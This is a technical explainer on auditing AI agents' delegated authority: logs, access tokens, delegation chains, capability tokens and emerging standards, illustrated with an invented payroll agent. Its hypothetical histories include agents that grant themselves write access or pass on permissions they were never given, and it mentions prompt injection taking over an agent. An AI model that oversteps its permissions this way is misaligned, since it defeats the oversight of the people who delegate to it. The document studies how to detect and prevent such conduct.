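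Signatures and hash chains, which link each entry to the one before, can help verify a log's integrity by exposing later edits, but they can't establish its completeness because they don't detect entries that were never written. In an experiment by Dai and colleagues that Zhao cites, a hash chain over the log that an agent's software kept about itself flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

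Contradicting a claim takes much less evidence than supporting it. In the case of tx-23, one authenticated email and a complete grant log were enough to contradict the claim. An audit that finds no violations supports a claim only if its records would have exposed any violation.

Identifying the sender in tx-23 depends on the assumption that the audited party never invents an action. The gateway establishes that an email left the firm, but the agent's own log entry identifies the agent as the sender. A company has little reason to fabricate evidence against itself, but an attacker who had taken over the agent's log might do so. If a break-in is suspected, the auditor should look for a second record of the sender. The model also assumes that an approval from a signed-in account came from the account holder, which excludes the possibility that a colleague used the holder's unlocked laptop.

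Even when all three conditions are met, an auditor may be unable to reach a "supported" verdict, for example if the agent can bypass the gateway. Zhao has not tested the method. The proposed test would plant known violations in a complete set of records, delete fields or whole logs, and count how often auditors reach the right verdict, including "undecidable" where that is correct.

### What the records leave open

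Alvarez's approval of tx-19 is as well documented as an approval can be, but no record shows what Alvarez understood when giving it. Alvarez may have read the attachment closely or barely looked at it. Asking a person to approve every email separately might make careful review less likely, because people who confirm many routine requests in a row tend to stop examining them. Zhao prefers one approval for a clearly limited batch, which an auditor can still check. The verdict also doesn't settle who is legally responsible for an email, because it concerns only the stated policy.

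Records can never fully establish the claim "every external action is logged", because an action might have bypassed every recorded path. It is also hard to tell from log fields whether an agent followed a rule about meaning, such as "disclose nothing that identifies the customer", because the answer depends on what the text reveals.

Claims that rest on an evaluation need a comparison with a trivial baseline. Zhao's example uses CatchBench, a benchmark of 1,187 agent configurations from six sources, to score methods for spotting configurations with more privilege than the task needs. A combination of five security rules scores 0.654 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls with both misses and false alarms. Flagging every configuration scores 0.601 and slightly beats the rules on two of the six sources. These scores don't show how well the rules would work in a new deployment.

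An approval record can also be complete and false. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) separates whether a decision record has the required form from whether its answers are specific enough to use, whether it is true, and whether the decision was good. Only the form can be checked mechanically. Brandes made 164 variants of three invented records, each with one defect, and checked them against a schema, a formal description of the fields a record must have. The schema rejected every variant that lacked a required field and accepted all the others. It also accepted a record whose claim, rule, scope and limits were blank, and a false record passed all of Brandes's checks. Because the records were invented, the results give little information about error rates in practice. But a neatly completed approval form is weak evidence that the manager made the decision it describes.

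### What comes from assurance and administrative law

Professional auditors already use much of this method. ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance engagements other than audits of historical financial information, requires practitioners to ask before accepting work whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence is obtainable. Zhao adapts this by replacing the criteria with the policy, and the subject matter with the actions and period. ISA 315, a standard for financial audits, separates occurrence (the recorded events happened) from completeness (every event was recorded). An auditor can test both by comparing the agent's log with the gateway's.

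Financial auditors can often test whether a company's books are complete by starting from an outside source, such as a third party's confirmation, and tracing it into the books. An agent's log has no outside source to compare it with unless somebody builds one. Companies also commonly separate the person who approves a payment from the person who makes it, whereas an agent often records its own approvals.

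Zhao leaves out sampling, the auditor's independence, and materiality, which is whether an error is large enough to matter. Without materiality, one bad email among ten thousand contradicts a claim about every email, just as five thousand would. A company that can tolerate a few exceptions should say so in the claim, for example by stating that at least 99.9% of emails met the policy. That claim needs a different decision rule.

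Brandes notes that US courts judge a government agency's action on the grounds the agency gave when it acted, and treat reasons supplied later as suspect. Similarly, a manager who explains in June why she approved an AI agent's access in April may be accurate, but a reader can't distinguish her explanation from a rationalisation, so she needs to record the purpose of the access when she grants it.

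### The logging duty in the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require some of these systems, those classed as high-risk, to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). The duty applies from 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) to AI systems in regulated products under Annex I. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, cites late technical standards and late national arrangements among the reasons for its changes.

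*Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, notes that employment is one of the Annex III fields, but that does not make every payroll agent high-risk. An agent that corrects overtime figures might fall outside the category while one that influences who gets promoted falls within it. A company would need legal advice on its particular use.

Where the duty does apply, the logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system once it is on the market, and monitoring its operation. The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification systems, whose logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. For other systems, the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record, as the appliedAI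 Institute's *Record keeping* guide notes.

Article 12 does not mention grants, delegations or the purpose of a permission, and it does not require anyone other than the agent to write the log. A company could apparently comply and still be unable to show who authorized any of the agent's actions. Technical standards may fill some of these gaps. In late September 2026, the international standard on AI logging was at the final-draft stage and a European one was awaiting approval, but Zhao had not been able to read either.

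### A worksheet for the payroll folder

The payroll agent has write access to the folder at noon, and somebody at the company says it "is authorized". To make that claim checkable, suppose version 2 of the company's payroll access policy requires every write entry on the folder's access list to carry an approval number. A payroll manager must have given the approval before the entry took effect and must not have withdrawn it, and the approval must be for a named task that is still open. The policy also forbids agents to create write entries for themselves or for other agents.

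| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim as stated | "The payroll agent is authorized." |
| Auditable claim | The agent's write access to the payroll folder at noon on 12 May 2026 met version 2 of the payroll access policy. |
| Actions and period | The change that created the agent's current entry, and every later change or withdrawal up to noon |
| Records and writers | Access-list change log (file server, exported by IT); log of approvals and withdrawals (approval system, exported by finance); task register (task system, exported by payroll) |
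| Supported if | All three records are complete for the period, a person made the entry, and its number leads to an earlier manager's approval for this month's overtime correction, which is still open and not withdrawn |
| Contradicted if | An agent made the entry, or its number leads to a closed task, a withdrawn approval, or nothing at all in a complete approval log |
| Undecidable if | Neither of the above holds because a record is missing; the auditor names it |
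| Out of reach | What the manager understood when she approved; whether approving was wise; legal responsibility |

Complete records support the claim under H1. Under H2 they contradict it, because the number leads to an approval for last month's task and the task register shows that the task has closed. If the company deletes approval records after thirty days, however, the auditor will find no record matching the number and must return "undecidable". The approval log therefore has to go back at least as far as the oldest permission still in use.

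Under H3 and H4, the change log shows that an agent created the entry, which contradicts the claim. The policy settles in advance whether the agent could add itself, the question that made H4 hard to judge. If the policy had not covered this, the auditor should have returned "undecidable" rather than choosing an interpretation after seeing the log. The agent can edit the access list, so the auditor must also confirm that it cannot edit the list's change log. If agents and staff shared a login, the auditor would face the same difficulty as with the fourth email.

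The claim that the agent then changed only the overtime figures needs a separate worksheet, and its required records include the file server's record of each write.

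## Reading a credential: what each field proves

The worksheet for the payroll folder calls for three records, and the agent's access token is not among them. The token is often the first thing an auditor receives, though, and its fields can show which entries to look for in those records. Suppose the file server kept a copy of this invented token, which the agent presented at noon on 12 May 2026:

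```
{
  "iss": "https://auth.company.example",
  "sub": "manager@company.example",
  "act": { "sub": "payroll-agent-7" },
  "aud": "https://files.company.example",
  "scope": "payroll.write",
  "iat": 1778585400,
  "exp": 1778589000,
  "jti": "tok-4c19",
  "cnf": { "jkt": "Zk3v...9QwE" }
}
```

This is a JSON Web Token (JWT), a common format for signed data. The JWT standard calls each named value a "claim", but "field" is clearer here because an audit also involves claims. The times, 11:30 and 12:30 UTC that day, are written as seconds since the start of 1970. The dots in the last value mark omitted characters.

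The agent obtained the token by exchange, sending the company's authorization server the manager's sign-in token from that morning and a credential of its own. The server checked the folder's access list, found that the agent could write there, and issued the new token.

### Checking the signature

A JWT consists of a header, the fields and a signature, separated by dots. Anyone can decode the header and fields without a key, so a readable token proves nothing by itself. To check the signature, the auditor needs the issuer's public key from a source the auditor already trusts, not from an address inside the token. The auditor confirms that the issuer uses the signing algorithm, then verifies the signature against the exact header and fields. Verification fails if even one character has changed.

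If the signature check succeeds, someone with the server's private key signed exactly these values. Usually that was the server, but a thief with the key could produce equally valid tokens. Some companies use a shared secret instead of a key pair, and then any service that can check a token could also have made it. To check an old token, the auditor needs the public key that was in use when it was signed, so the company has to keep its retired public keys.

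The signature covers every field, but the server got the values from different sources. It read the time from its own clock and took the scope from an access list that other people and programs can edit. The exchange standard by Jones and colleagues sets no requirements for the trust model behind a token, so the auditor has to find out how this server fills in each field.

### Issuer, audience, times and scope

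`iss` identifies the issuer. The signature shows which key signed the token, and the file server's settings link that key to the company's authorization server. Those settings are worth checking, because a file server that also trusts a forgotten test server would accept that server's tokens.

The `aud` (audience) field identifies the service the issuer meant the token for. Another service will reject a file-server token if it checks this field. Only the file server's log can show that the agent used the token there.

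`iat` and `exp` record when the token was issued and when it expires. At noon the token was thirty minutes old, but that doesn't show when the permission was granted. The expiry time also doesn't reliably show how long the manager's own session lasts. Jones and colleagues treat an exchange as a one-time event, so renewing her sign-in token later would not normally change the agent's token.

The meaning of `scope` depends on the service, so the auditor needs the file server's documentation to know whether `payroll.write` includes deleting files. A request that lists several scopes and several services asks for every scope at every service. An agent that requests `read` and `write` at both the payroll and personnel services is asking for four rights, including write access to personnel files that its task may not require. If the server grants a different scope from the one the agent requested,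 its response must state the scope it granted, so comparing the request with the response can show whether the server narrowed the access.

### Token identifier and key binding

`jti` is a label that the authorization server gives to one token. It proves almost nothing alone, but it may be the most useful field for an audit because it can link an entry in the file server's log to the authorization server's record of issuing the token. If the company keeps such a record, it should show which program requested the token, what credentials the program sent, and which rule the authorization server applied.

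`cnf` holds the fingerprint of a public key. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), an extension to OAuth, uses it to tie the token to whoever has the matching private key. With each request, the agent signs a statement containing the type of request, the address, the time and a fingerprint of the token. The file server checks that statement against `cnf`. NIST expects DPoP to mitigate many token thefts.

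To show that the file server made this check at noon, the auditor needs the agent's signed statement or a log of the result, because the saved token does not show it. The statement leaves out the body of the request, so it cannot show which overtime figure the agent changed. Control of the key also does not show whose request led the agent to use it.

### The manager and the agent

The `sub` (subject) field holds the manager's identifier and the `act` (actor) field holds the agent's, which together mean that the agent is acting on the manager's behalf. The authorization server vouches for both fields. It checked a credential from the manager and one from the agent, so the fields are decent evidence that the manager had signed in and that the agent requested the token. But the server did not prompt her to approve write access to the folder, so `sub` would hold her identifier even under H3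 and H4, in which she never approved it.

A token can also leave the agent out. In the exchange protocol, a request must include a token for the subject, but a token for the actor is optional. If the request includes only the subject's token, the result can only be an impersonation token, which has the manager in `sub` and no `act`. Even if the agent supplies both, whether the new token contains both parties depends on the server's policy. A missing `act` therefore doesn't prove that the manager made the request herself.

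Some tokens have a `client_id` field, which identifies the software that requested the token. South warns that MCP's open registration let any program obtain a client ID without a link to a real developer or company, so the ID may not show who is responsible for the agent.

The manager's sign-in token may contain `may_act`, which identifies a party eligible to act for her. If the auditor can obtain that token, the field is some evidence that the server had grounds to accept the agent. The field covers only identity, so it doesn't show which job the party may do for her. Under the standard, an expiry time or audience placed inside `may_act` has no meaning.

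An `act` entry can contain another one. If a scheduling agent had passed the job to the payroll agent, the outer entry would identify the payroll agent and the inner entry the scheduling agent. A service that receives such a token must base its access decision only on the top-level fields and the current actor. Jones and colleagues call earlier actors "informational only". In H3, then, if the inner entry identified a read-only agent, a file server following the standard could not refuse the request for that reason.

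The rule applies to the service that consumes the token. An authorization server can still apply its own policy before issuing one, and an auditor can read the inner entries. Those entries need further checking because token exchange does not define how to validate a delegation path, as Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) note in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*.

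### Whether the token was still good at noon

Revocation means that the authorization server stops honouring a token before it expires, but the token's signature remains valid. To check for revocation, the file server can use token introspection, in which it sends the token to the authorization server and the server replies whether the token is active. The reply may also include fields such as the subject, scope and actor. Introspection is the usual way to get information about an opaque token, a string that the receiving service cannot read for itself.

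Many services skip this step and check only the signature and expiry time, which is faster. If the company revoked the agent's token at 11:45, a file server that works this way would keep accepting it until 12:30. An auditor should find out which method the file server used.

Introspection returns the token's status when the query is made. An auditor who submits the noon token in June will learn that it is inactive, which is true of any expired token, and the reply may not include a reason. Evidence of the token's status at noon has to come from the file server's saved introspection reply or the authorization server's revocation log.

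Even a prompt revocation may leave other tokens working. Under the exchange standard, whether revoking one token also revokes another depends on the implementation. The company could revoke the manager's sign-in token at 11:45 and leave the agent's exchanged token valid for another 45 minutes. South regards revocation as a largely unsolved problem, especially for tokens that a holder can narrow and pass on without contacting the issuer. The paper points to the Shared Signals Framework, a protocol services can use to notify one another of revocations. It also suggests limiting the number of operations each credential allows, which would cap the damage from a late revocation.

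Revoking a token does not remove the agent's entry from the access list, and if the entry stays, the agent may obtain a new token. South therefore distinguishes revoking an agent's session from removing the agent, which includes deleting its identifier from every access list.

### Other credentials an agent may carry

Many agents present a credential less informative than the payroll token, such as an API key, which is usually a long random string that a service accepts from anyone who has it. NIST notes that neither API keys nor ordinary bearer tokens prove the holder's identity, and that people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs.

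South describes a gateway that reads an agent's detailed token and exchanges it for a plain API key because an older service expects one. The older service's log may then contain only the key, in which case the auditor will need the gateway's log to identify the manager and the agent.

SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is a standard for issuing short-lived certificates or tokens to running programs ("workloads"). The issuing system first checks properties of the program, such as where it is running, so the program does not need a stored password. This works well inside one organisation, but an outside company that cannot inspect the machines has less reason to rely on the result.

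A verifiable credential is a signed set of statements about a person, program or organisation, in a format from the W3C, a web standards body. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) points out that a credential's holder can present it without relying on a single identity provider and can disclose only the statements a service needs.

| Credential | Proves | Does not prove | Record to ask for next |
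|---|---|---|---|
| API key | The caller had a key that the service accepts | Who the caller was, or on whose behalf it acted | Register of keys, showing who received each one and for what |
| Signed bearer token | The issuer signed these fields, and the caller had a copy | That the caller was the party in the token | Issue record for the token identifier |
| Key-bound token (DPoP) | The caller also controlled the matching private key | Who approved the permission, or what led to the request | The agent's signed statement, and the record of who registered the key |
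| Workload identity (SPIFFE) | An issuing system recognised the running program | What the program may do, and for whom | Registration and deployment records, plus a separate grant |
| Verifiable credential | An issuer signed these statements, and nobody has altered them | That the statements are true, or that the issuer had the right to make them | Evidence of the issuer's authority, and the credential's current status |

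### What attestation shows about the agent's software

Attestation is evidence about which software is running and where. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the identities of the trained model, the configured agent and the running workload from one another and from the authority delegated to it. Evidence about one may reveal little about the others. For example, a model card is a developer's description of a model and does not prove that a company deployed that model. A workload identity authenticates what they call "the container and not the content". One agent configuration may also run as thousands of workloads at once.

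*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stronger check on the code. A developer publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the program without revealing it. Special software then runs the program and produces a mathematical proof that the committed program turned the given inputs into the given output. Another party can verify the proof without seeing the code or any private inputs, and can therefore detect a substituted program. The design also links the agent to a registered owner.

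None of this shows that the owner permitted a particular action. In the same design, the agent must present a separate verifiable credential to show the user's permission. A payroll agent running the approved code could have gained write access through any of the four histories, and the proof about its code would be valid in each.

### The payroll token under H1 to H4

At 11:30 the access list contained the same entry in all four histories. The authorization server built the token from that list, the manager's sign-in and the agent's credential, so every field in the token can be identical across the four. Looking up `tok-4c19` in the issue record would not help much, because the record would lead back to the same access list. The auditor would have to check the list's change log.

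The company could add two fields of its own: `grant_ref`, the number of the approval behind the permission, and `grant_time`, when the manager gave that approval. Under H1 they might hold A-2207 and 4 May. Under H2 they might hold A-1986 and 30 March, and looking up A-1986 would lead to a closed task. The earlier date alone would only hint at H2, since a manager can approve work that lasts for months.

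Under H3 and H4 there is no approval to cite, so the server should either refuse to issue the token or leave the fields empty. Empty fields would distinguish H3 and H4 from H1 and H2, but the auditor would still need the change log to tell a second agent's edit from the payroll agent's own.

How much `grant_ref` proves depends on where the server gets the number. If the server copies it from a comment in the access-list entry, the agent in H4 could have typed in a genuine number from someone else's approval when it added itself to the list. The server should look up the number in the approval system and confirm that the approval covers this agent, folder and right.

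A credential may also include `auth_time`, a field from OpenID Connect, the sign-in layer built on OAuth. It gives the time the user signed in, not the time of an approval.

### Proposals for agents

South and colleagues proposed extending OpenID Connect so that an agent would carry three linked tokens:

- a user ID token, the ordinary sign-in token with information about the person;
- an agent-ID token, which identifies the agent and may describe its capabilities and limits;
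- a delegation token, which the person signs to authorize the agent, with references to the other tokens and conditions such as an expiry time.

The delegation token would help most with the payroll case, because the manager would sign it herself. Under H3 and H4, the agent would have no such token for write access. Under H2, the agent would have one, and the token's expiry time or its summary of the agent's goal, which is optional in the proposal, might show that the token belonged to the earlier task. The signature could mislead if the manager's software applied it automatically, since it would then show only that the software had used her key.

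The proposal's designers acknowledge its drawbacks. Users might have to sign in repeatedly to authorize an agent at different services. Presenting the delegation token directly would avoid this, but the service would lose some assurance that the token was fresh. The identity provider could also track an agent's activity across services. Verifiable credentials reduce dependence on one provider, but developers would have to do more work to reproduce the renewal, revocation and audience checks that OpenID Connect already supports.

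In the OpenID Foundation paper of October 2025, South recommended on-behalf-of tokens much like the payroll agent's. These tokens identify the user in `sub` and the agent in `act` or the similar `azp` field, so logs can show both. South also discussed adding `agent_model`, `agent_provider` and `agent_version` to an agent's identity token. These fields would help an auditor identify the software involved in an incident, but they do not refer to an approval.

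### Adoption by late 2026

A company could already use published standards to issue a token like the payroll agent's, but a common way to describe agents in such tokens was still in draft. McGuinness (2026) observes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing specifications define no consistent way to represent delegated actors across several common token types. This IETF draft would give `act` a common structure and add `sub_profile`, a field that lets software classify the actor. It was an individual submission, due to expire on 1 November 2026.

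Products had developed faster, but in different ways. South lists Microsoft Entra Agent ID and an Okta product among the systems for registering and managing agents, and warns that they have limited interoperability. In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues found incompatible credential formats and delegation rules across the products they surveyed. They rated SPIFFE and related work on workload identity as ready for production, but only for identity, and OAuth 2.0 as a partial solution for agents.

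NIST was still gathering evidence when Booth and colleagues asked, in its concept paper, what metadata an agent's identity should include, whether the identity should be temporary or fixed, and whether to tie it to hardware, software or an organisation, according to *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the programme entry for a talk scheduled for November.

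In its August post, NIST pointed to Rich Authorization Requests, which can replace a short scope with structured details of what an agent may do. A company could include an approval number in those details, but it would have to define that field itself and make its services check it. By the time of that post, NIST had released a draft on protecting tokens but was still planning its publications on putting agent identity standards into practice.

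## Tracing delegated authority back to the person who granted it

A token's nested `act` entries can list every agent that passed a job along, but only the token's latest issuer signs that list. To check the earlier handovers without relying on that issuer, an auditor needs a signed record of each one. A delegation chain is a series of these records, called hops, from the original grant to the agent that made the request.

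### The checks, in order

Suppose the record of hop i contains a giver, a receiver, a set of permissions Pᵢ, an expiry time Tᵢ and a fingerprint of the record before it, and the giver signs all of this. To verify a chain of n hops, the auditor works through these steps:

1. Start from a trusted root. The first giver should be a person whose public key the auditor has from an outside source. A separate record, such as the company's list of payroll managers, should show that she had the right to grant these permissions.
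2. Check the signature on every record against its giver's key.
3. Check the links. The giver of each hop must be the receiver of the hop before it, and the fingerprints must match.
4. Check that scope and lifetime never widen: Pᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Pᵢ and Tᵢ₊₁ ≤ Tᵢ for every hop.
5. Check that nobody had withdrawn any hop by the time of the request. Withdrawing one hop should also end the hops that depend on it.
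6. Check that the last hop covers the request. Its receiver must be the agent that made the request, Pₙ must include the requested action, and Tₙ must not have passed.

Step 3 is easy to skip because every signature can be genuine even when the records come from different jobs. An agent could put the manager's signed approval for one job in front of a hand-over from another. The fingerprint reveals the mismatch because the hand-over record points to a different predecessor.

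Step 4 needs agreed rules for comparing permissions. Comparing sets of exact names is simple, but a file server might treat `payroll:write` as including deletion, or accept `payroll:*` for every operation. Two verifiers with different rules could disagree about the same chain.

### H3 as a three-hop chain

In H3, an agent with only read access passed on write access. Suppose the manager gave a job to a scheduling agent, which passed part of it to a records agent, which then passed work to the payroll agent. At noon on 12 May, the payroll agent asks to write to the folder and presents this chain:

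| Hop | Giver and receiver | Permissions | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Manager to scheduling agent | P₁ = {timesheets:read, payroll:read, payroll:write} | 18:00 |
| 2 | Scheduling agent to records agent | P₂ = {timesheets:read, payroll:read} | 15:00 |
| 3 | Records agent to payroll agent | P₃ = {payroll:read, payroll:write} | 13:00 |

Suppose the signatures and links are valid, nobody has withdrawn a hop, the expiry times only get earlier, P₃ includes the requested permission, and P₂ is a subset of P₁. The chain still fails at step 4 because P₃ contains `payroll:write`, which P₂ lacks.

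A verifier that compared the last hop only with the manager's original grant would miss this, because P₃ is a subset of P₁. The manager let the scheduling agent write to the folder, but the scheduling agent withheld that permission from the records agent, which passed it on anyway. To detect this, the verifier must compare each hop with the one before it.

Some verifiers would reject the whole chain. Others would allow only what every hop permits, which here is P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ P₃ = {payroll:read}. Both kinds would refuse the write, but the second would still let the payroll agent read the folder. Unless the second kind also logs the mismatch, an auditor may never learn that the records agent tried to pass on too much authority.

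If P₂ had included `payroll:write`, the chain would have passed. The auditor could then trace the write permission to the manager, but the chain would not show how the payroll agent used it, including whether it entered the correct overtime figure.

The same procedure rejects H4 at step 1, because the agent's own edit to the access list is not a grant from a trusted person. It may not reject H2, because a chain built on the manager's approval for last month's task could pass every check if the approval had no expiry date and nobody withdrew it. To prevent this, the record would also need to identify the task that the manager approved.

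### Macaroons

Arnar Birgisson and colleagues introduced macaroons in 2014 as tokens that a holder can restrict without contacting the issuer. Macaroons rely on HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a message to produce a short code. Nobody can feasibly compute the code for a new message without the key, and the code does not reveal the key.

Suppose the file server has a secret key K and issues a macaroon for reading and writing the payroll folder:

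1. The server chooses an identifier, id, computes s₀ = HMAC(K, id), and gives (id, s₀) to the scheduling agent.
2. The scheduling agent adds the restriction c₁, "operation = read". It computes s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁) and passes (id, c₁, s₁) to the records agent, leaving out s₀.
3. The records agent adds c₂, "time before 13:00". It computes s₂ = HMAC(s₁, c₂) and passes (id, c₁, c₂, s₂) to the payroll agent.
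4. When the payroll agent presents the macaroon, the server starts from K and recomputes all three codes. If the last one matches s₂, the server checks that the request satisfies both restrictions.

The payroll agent cannot remove c₁, because it would need HMAC(s₀, c₂) and cannot work back from s₂ to s₀. Adding "operation = write" would not help either, since the server requires every restriction to hold and no request is both a read and a write. The agent therefore cannot achieve the widening in H3 by editing the token.

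The records agent could still gain write access by finding an older copy of the macaroon, for example in a log file. The scheduling agent's original, (id, s₀), still works and has neither restriction.

Macaroons are less helpful for working out who delegated to whom. The codes show that some holder added each restriction, but not which holder. An auditor also needs K to check the codes, and anyone with K can create new macaroons. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026), which proposes a competing design, makes the same criticism. In practice, an outside auditor would have to ask the server whether a macaroon is genuine.

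Cryptography can't correct a first permission that was too broad. Zhou and Zhang describe CAPMAS, a system that selects an agent's scope by comparing the meaning of the task with the available permissions, then records that scope in a macaroon, a type of token. Later holders can't widen the scope, but a mistake in selecting it would pass down the whole delegation chain.

### How Biscuit and UCAN differ

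Biscuit also lets holders add restrictions to a token, but it replaces the shared secret with public-key signatures. The issuer signs the first block of the token, and later holders append their own blocks. Anyone with the issuer's public key, including an outside auditor, can verify the token without being able to forge one.

Biscuit's restrictions are small programs in Datalog, a logic language. For instance, a rule can accept a request only if the tool is on a list and the time is before 13:00. Prakash considers macaroon restrictions too simple for such policies, although what a macaroon restriction can express depends largely on what the receiving service can interpret. However, a hostile Biscuit token with complicated Datalog rules could use up the verifier's processing time.

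UCAN (User Controlled Authorization Networks) makes each delegation a separate signed token. The token identifies the giver and receiver, and includes or refers to the token from which the giver got its authority. This closely matches the six-step procedure because the verifier can see each party and compare the permissions in neighbouring tokens. UCAN identifies parties by decentralized identifiers (DIDs), which a party can control without a central registry.

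Prakash criticises UCAN for depending on DIDs, and reports that nesting each token inside the next makes the total size grow quadratically with the number of hops. Storing the earlier tokens elsewhere and including only their hashes would avoid most of that growth, but the verifier would have to fetch those tokens.

### The Agent Identity Protocol

Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) builds on Biscuit and adds ways to identify agents and to carry tokens over MCP, ordinary web requests and Agent2Agent (A2A), Google's protocol for communication between agents. Its "invocation-bound capability tokens" come in two forms. A compact token is a signed JWT for a single hop. A chained token contains several blocks:

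- An authority block sets the original permissions, spending limit, expiry time and maximum number of delegations.
- A delegation block identifies the giver and receiver, narrows the permissions, and gives a reason for the hand-over. Verifiers must reject a block with no reason.
- An optional completion block records the result, its cost and whether anyone checked it.

In one of Prakash's examples, an orchestrating agent starts with every tool and a budget of $5.00. It gives a research agent two tools and $0.50, and the research agent gives a temporary helper one tool and $0.10. The helper's identifier is its own public key, so it needs no registration.

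The mandatory reason would be useful in H2, where a block with the reason "correct April overtime" would make last month's grant easy to recognise. But the software checks only that the field isn't empty, so an agent could write "payroll work" every time.

A chained AIP token doesn't necessarily lead to a person. Prakash lets either a human or a system sign the authority block, and in the worked example "the human's system" signs it. An auditor would still need a record connecting that signature to something the manager did. In the same example, the receiving server looks up only the root's public key, so the auditor should confirm that the software ties each block to the named agent's own key before relying on the names of the agents in the middle.

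The completion block comes closest to showing what an agent did, but by default it is only the agent's own signed report. Prakash allows the delegating agent or an outside party to add a signed confirmation, though version 1 does not require one. Prakash also states that the token cannot prevent an agent from using a permission harmfully within its limits.

Checking a token is fast. On one laptop, verifying a compact token took an average of 0.049 milliseconds in Rust and 0.189 in Python. A chained token with five delegations took less than 0.75 milliseconds in either language. Prakash also ran ten delegations between agents using Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model. AIP added 2.35 milliseconds to an average total of 2,749, or 0.086%. Apart from the calls to Gemini, the traffic stayed on one machine, so the tests provide little evidence about delays between companies.

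AIP also rejected all 600 attempted attacks, six kinds repeated 100 times each. An ordinary signed JWT stopped four of the six. It missed delegations beyond the permitted depth and delegations without a reason, but it has no rule about either. The result confirms that AIP enforces its own rules in these cases. Repeating much the same check 100 times adds little evidence about attacks Prakash did not think of.

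### Drafts at the IETF

Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and an individual submission has no official standing. A working group that adopts a draft has agreed to develop it, but the draft is still not a standard.

The rule about chat confirmations in the tx-23 case comes from *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026). The draft describes an Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), which combines existing standards rather than defining a new protocol. Each agent gets one stable identifier and short-lived credentials, and obtains access through OAuth. The language model must never receive the credentials, because hostile text could cause it to reveal them.

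Under AIMS, an agent that needs access to another organisation presents its current token and receives a signed grant meant for that organisation's authorization server. It then trades the grant there for an access token. A service that receives the access token can swap it for a transaction token for internal use. The transaction token is tied to one operation and details such as the payment amount, so a thief who finds it in a log cannot use it for a different payment.

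For an auditor, the main weakness is that the minimum audit record in the July version includes the agent that made the request and the user or system it represented, but has no field for agents between them. Kasselman and colleagues recommend that operators be able to reconstruct the complete chain, but they do not define a signed format for it.

*Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (Munoz, 2026) proposes such a format. WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) is the IETF working group on identities for running programs. In the draft, a "Permit" is a signed record of the decision to allow one action. A child Permit can refer to its parent, and a verifier checks that the child's authority is equal to or narrower than the parent's under declared comparison rules. Under the draft, verifiers must not accept matching token fields instead.

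The accompanying software implements only part of the design. Munoz reports that it does not fill in the field for the person or system an agent represents, put a reference to the Permit in access tokens, or carry out token exchange. In a payroll audit, the empty field could leave a properly signed decision with no record of whom the agent acted for. The software enforces narrowing when it issues a Permit, but a later verifier can check only the fields published in the comparison rules.

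The IETF's WIMSE group does not appear to have had its own delegation-chain specification by mid-2026. Its document page, *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)*, listed seven group drafts in June, covering subjects such as architecture, identifiers and workload credentials. In early September, people on the group's mailing list were still discussing a separate draft on mapping delegation across organisations.

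*Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) proposes that the user sign a receipt before the agent runs. The receipt lists the allowed and forbidden actions, a time window, and a fingerprint of the operator's instructions to the agent. If the operator later changes those instructions, they no longer match the fingerprint. The software must also publish the receipt to an append-only log, where participants can add entries but cannot remove them undetected.

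When an orchestrating agent delegates part of the job, it issues a sub-receipt that contains the parent receipt's identifier. The orchestrator signs that identifier together with the sub-receipt's own, and the verifier checks that the sub-receipt stays within the parent's scope. Only the root receipt needs the user's signature.

Nelson also lets a receipt include a fingerprint of the user's roles and entitlements at the time of signing. If the manager has since moved out of payroll, a verifier with her current roles can detect the change. By default, though, the verifier still permits the action and only requests fresh authorization. The requirement to check online for withdrawal is off by default.

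| Proposal | Status in early October 2026 | Who or what signs the root |
|---|---|---|
| AIP (Prakash) | Research paper with open-source code | A person or a system |
| AIMS (Kasselman and colleagues) | Adopted by the WIMSE group; a group draft had replaced the individual one by 9 September | An authorization server |
| Authorization-evidence records (Munoz) | Individual submission, version 01, expires 19 January 2027 | The issuer of the Permit |
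| Delegation Receipts (Nelson) | Independent submission, version 10, expires 15 December 2026 | The user |

Munoz's July draft describes AIMS as an individual document, which was accurate then, but AIMS's status has since changed. Munoz and Nelson both work for companies that offer implementations of their proposals, Keel API and Authproof respectively.

### What existing systems provide

In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) assessed existing systems by assuming that an attacker completely controls the agent's language model, for example through prompt injection, in which hostile text leads the model to follow the attacker's instructions. A system passes only if the agent still can't exceed the authority someone delegated to it.

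The researchers examined three popular toolkits for building agents, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen. For LangGraph, they ran a real workflow with a scripted agent in place of the model and checked whether the toolkit stopped calls outside the agent's task. They inspected the code of the other two but did not run the same test. None of the three met any of the researchers' eight requirements by default. The toolkits are not presented as authorization systems, so these gaps are more a list of what developers have to add than defects in the products.

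They assessed MCP from its July 2026 authorization specification and compared nine standards and token formats in the same way. The table gives their ratings for MCP and lists the standards they rated as directly meeting each requirement. In mutual TLS, both sides of a connection prove their identity with certificates.

| Requirement | MCP | Standards that directly meet it |
|---|---|---|
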